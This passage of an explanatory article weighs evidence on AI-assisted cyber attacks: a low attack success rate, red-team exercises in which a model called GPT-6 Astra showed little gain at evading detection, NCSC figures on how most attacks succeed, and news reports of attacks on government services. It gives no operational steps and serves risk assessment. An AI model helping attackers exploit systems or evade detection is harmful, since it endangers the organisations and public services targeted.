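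A 10% success rate would still be serious if an attacker could cheaply target thousands of organisations. The low rate also suggests that forecasters should track the weakest of the skills an attack requires, as well as the most impressive. In Irregular's exercises, GPT-6 Astra was barely better than its predecessor at evasion, and progress in coding may do little to change that.

Most successful attacks don't depend on the skills that coding training is most likely to improve. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year covered by its review and classed 80 as nationally significant, and it says most successful attacks still use known vulnerabilities, weak passwords and other login details, or deception of staff. A model that writes better exploits could make attacks on known vulnerabilities faster and more common, but it adds little where an attacker can log in with a stolen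 password.

News outlets are now reporting AI-assisted attacks. The Jakarta Post lists the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department among recent targets, and Engadget reports that an attack using AI took some of the UK's online benefits services down for days. Neither outlet says which models the attackers used or how much the models contributed. To connect the forecasts with real harm, investigators would need to record those details, along with how the attackers got in and whether they would have succeeded without AI.
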